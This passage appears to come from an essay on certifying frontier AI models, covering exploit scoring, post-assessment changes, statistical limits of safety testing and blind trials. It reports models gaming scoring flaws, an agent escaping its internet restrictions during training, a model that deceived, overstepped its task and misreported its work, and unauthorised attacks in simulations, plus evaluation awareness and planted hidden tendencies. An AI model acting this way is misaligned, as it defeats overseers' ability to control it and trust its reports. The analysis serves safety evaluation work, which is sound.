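The same test results can give different success rates and time horizons, depending on how exploits are scored. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person ten hours. It completes 45 properly, fails 35, and passes the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting the exploits as failures gives a success rate of 45 percent, which puts the model's 50 percent time horizon below ten hours. Counting them as successes gives 65 percent and a horizon above ten hours. Excluding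 them gives 56 percent (45 of 80). Each choice is defensible, because a model that finds such flaws may be very capable even though it hasn't done the task.

If a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above ten hours, it couldn't have said whether this model needed them. A better-written standard would specify in advance how to count exploits, but whoever wrote it would need to foresee that models would exploit the scoring. Assessors who study one model at a time can read the records and see what happened, but they still have to decide what those records imply about real work. For that they need some general view of what the tasks measure.

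### Changes after the assessment

Developers often update a model or connect it to new tools after assessing it. If a company offers ten optional tools, customers can combine them in 1,024 ways, including using none. Assessors can't test every combination, so they have to assume that some are similar enough for the same verdict to apply. Strictly applying the rule that a certificate lapses when the system changes would require a new assessment for almost every customer.

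A capable agent may also change its own situation. On 20 September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training offline got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Any conclusions OpenAI had reached by assuming the agent had no internet access no longer applied. The delay also makes it plausible that harm might come faster than the response, which is the worry in the cyber template.

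This makes the operating domain a less secure limit than it is for most machines, such as aircraft, which don't modify themselves. The safety case for an agent that looks for tools also has to prove that the agent will stay within its domain.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its task without checking back. However, it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. A more persistent model may also be more likely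 to continue when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI needed only evidence about one model to reach this decision, not a general theory of AI safety, as particularists would expect. But the same kind of evidence is much less useful for showing that a model is safe.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it misreports its actions in fewer than one task in 1,000, and the model does so three times in 100 tests. A model within the limit would have at most about a one in 6,700 chance of misreporting that often, so the developer has strong grounds for withholding this one. If the model had misreported nothing in the 100 tests, the developer would still have far too little evidence that it met the limit, because a model that misreports once in 50 tasks, 20 times the limit, would have a 13 percent chance of the same result.

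When a safety limit is strict, tests can more easily show that a model exceeds it than that the model stays within it. If the developer claimed only that the model usually reports its actions correctly, 100 tests would be enough to confirm or refute the claim. Safety limits are usually strict, however, and evaluation awareness makes the asymmetry worse, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test can pass any number of tests and still exceed the limit in use.

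Failures in tests can mislead too. A model that recognises a simulation might ignore its instructions because nothing real is at stake, then follow them in real use. But a developer doesn't need certainty to withhold a model. If OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost some months of sales, whereas releasing an unsafe model might have caused damage it couldn't undo.

A developer's decision to release a model proves little about its safety. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra fit to release, and later in September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters for these tests, so the result concerns the model's own tendencies more than the product customers use. It is a reason to doubt any argument that GPT-6 Astra is safe because the model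 itself can be trusted, but an argument that safeguards keep it under control could still succeed.

### What would show whether evidence about one model is enough

Some of these difficulties mainly require better evidence about each model. Assessors can monitor a model during training, examine its internal workings and repeat their tests after an update. They can do all of this without a decision procedure. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that a fixed common standard could become outdated quickly.

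Companies are still moving towards shared rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's account of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. OpenAI has also proposed that developers show that their safeguards are adequate before taking AI past agreed limits, beginning with a check on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass the check. Shared limits could keep a cautious company from falling behind its competitors, but they wouldn't measure how often a dangerous model passes.

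The inability argument lacks that miss rate, and the other two arguments need it too. People can learn it only by applying the same methods to many models, so it belongs to a reliability record. The particularist therefore doesn't need the strongest kinds of general method, but does need general knowledge of how well assessments of frontier models work.

A blind trial could help show whether case-specific evidence holds for frontier models. Like the engineer who planted biases in bid scorers to check her test suite, researchers would give some frontier-scale models a hidden dangerous ability or tendency, then let assessors study the whole set using any methods they chose. If the assessors caught nearly all the dangerous models, including those from developers and generations they had never worked with, evidence about one model could support a certificate even without a common standard. If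 their success rate dropped without warning from one generation to the next, a clean result for the newest model would be weak evidence of safety, however many tests they had run.

Since planted faults may not resemble natural ones, the trial would need to be supplemented with a second check. Goemans and colleagues mention "prediction evals", which measure how well someone can forecast a model's behaviour in untested conditions. Before each release, a developer could publish a forecast of, for example, how often the model will exceed its authorisation in real use, and let outsiders compare it with the monitoring records a few months later. A run of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the tests measure what they should. If real failures kept exceeding the forecasts, developers would have to find out what their tests were missing before anyone relied on them for the next model.
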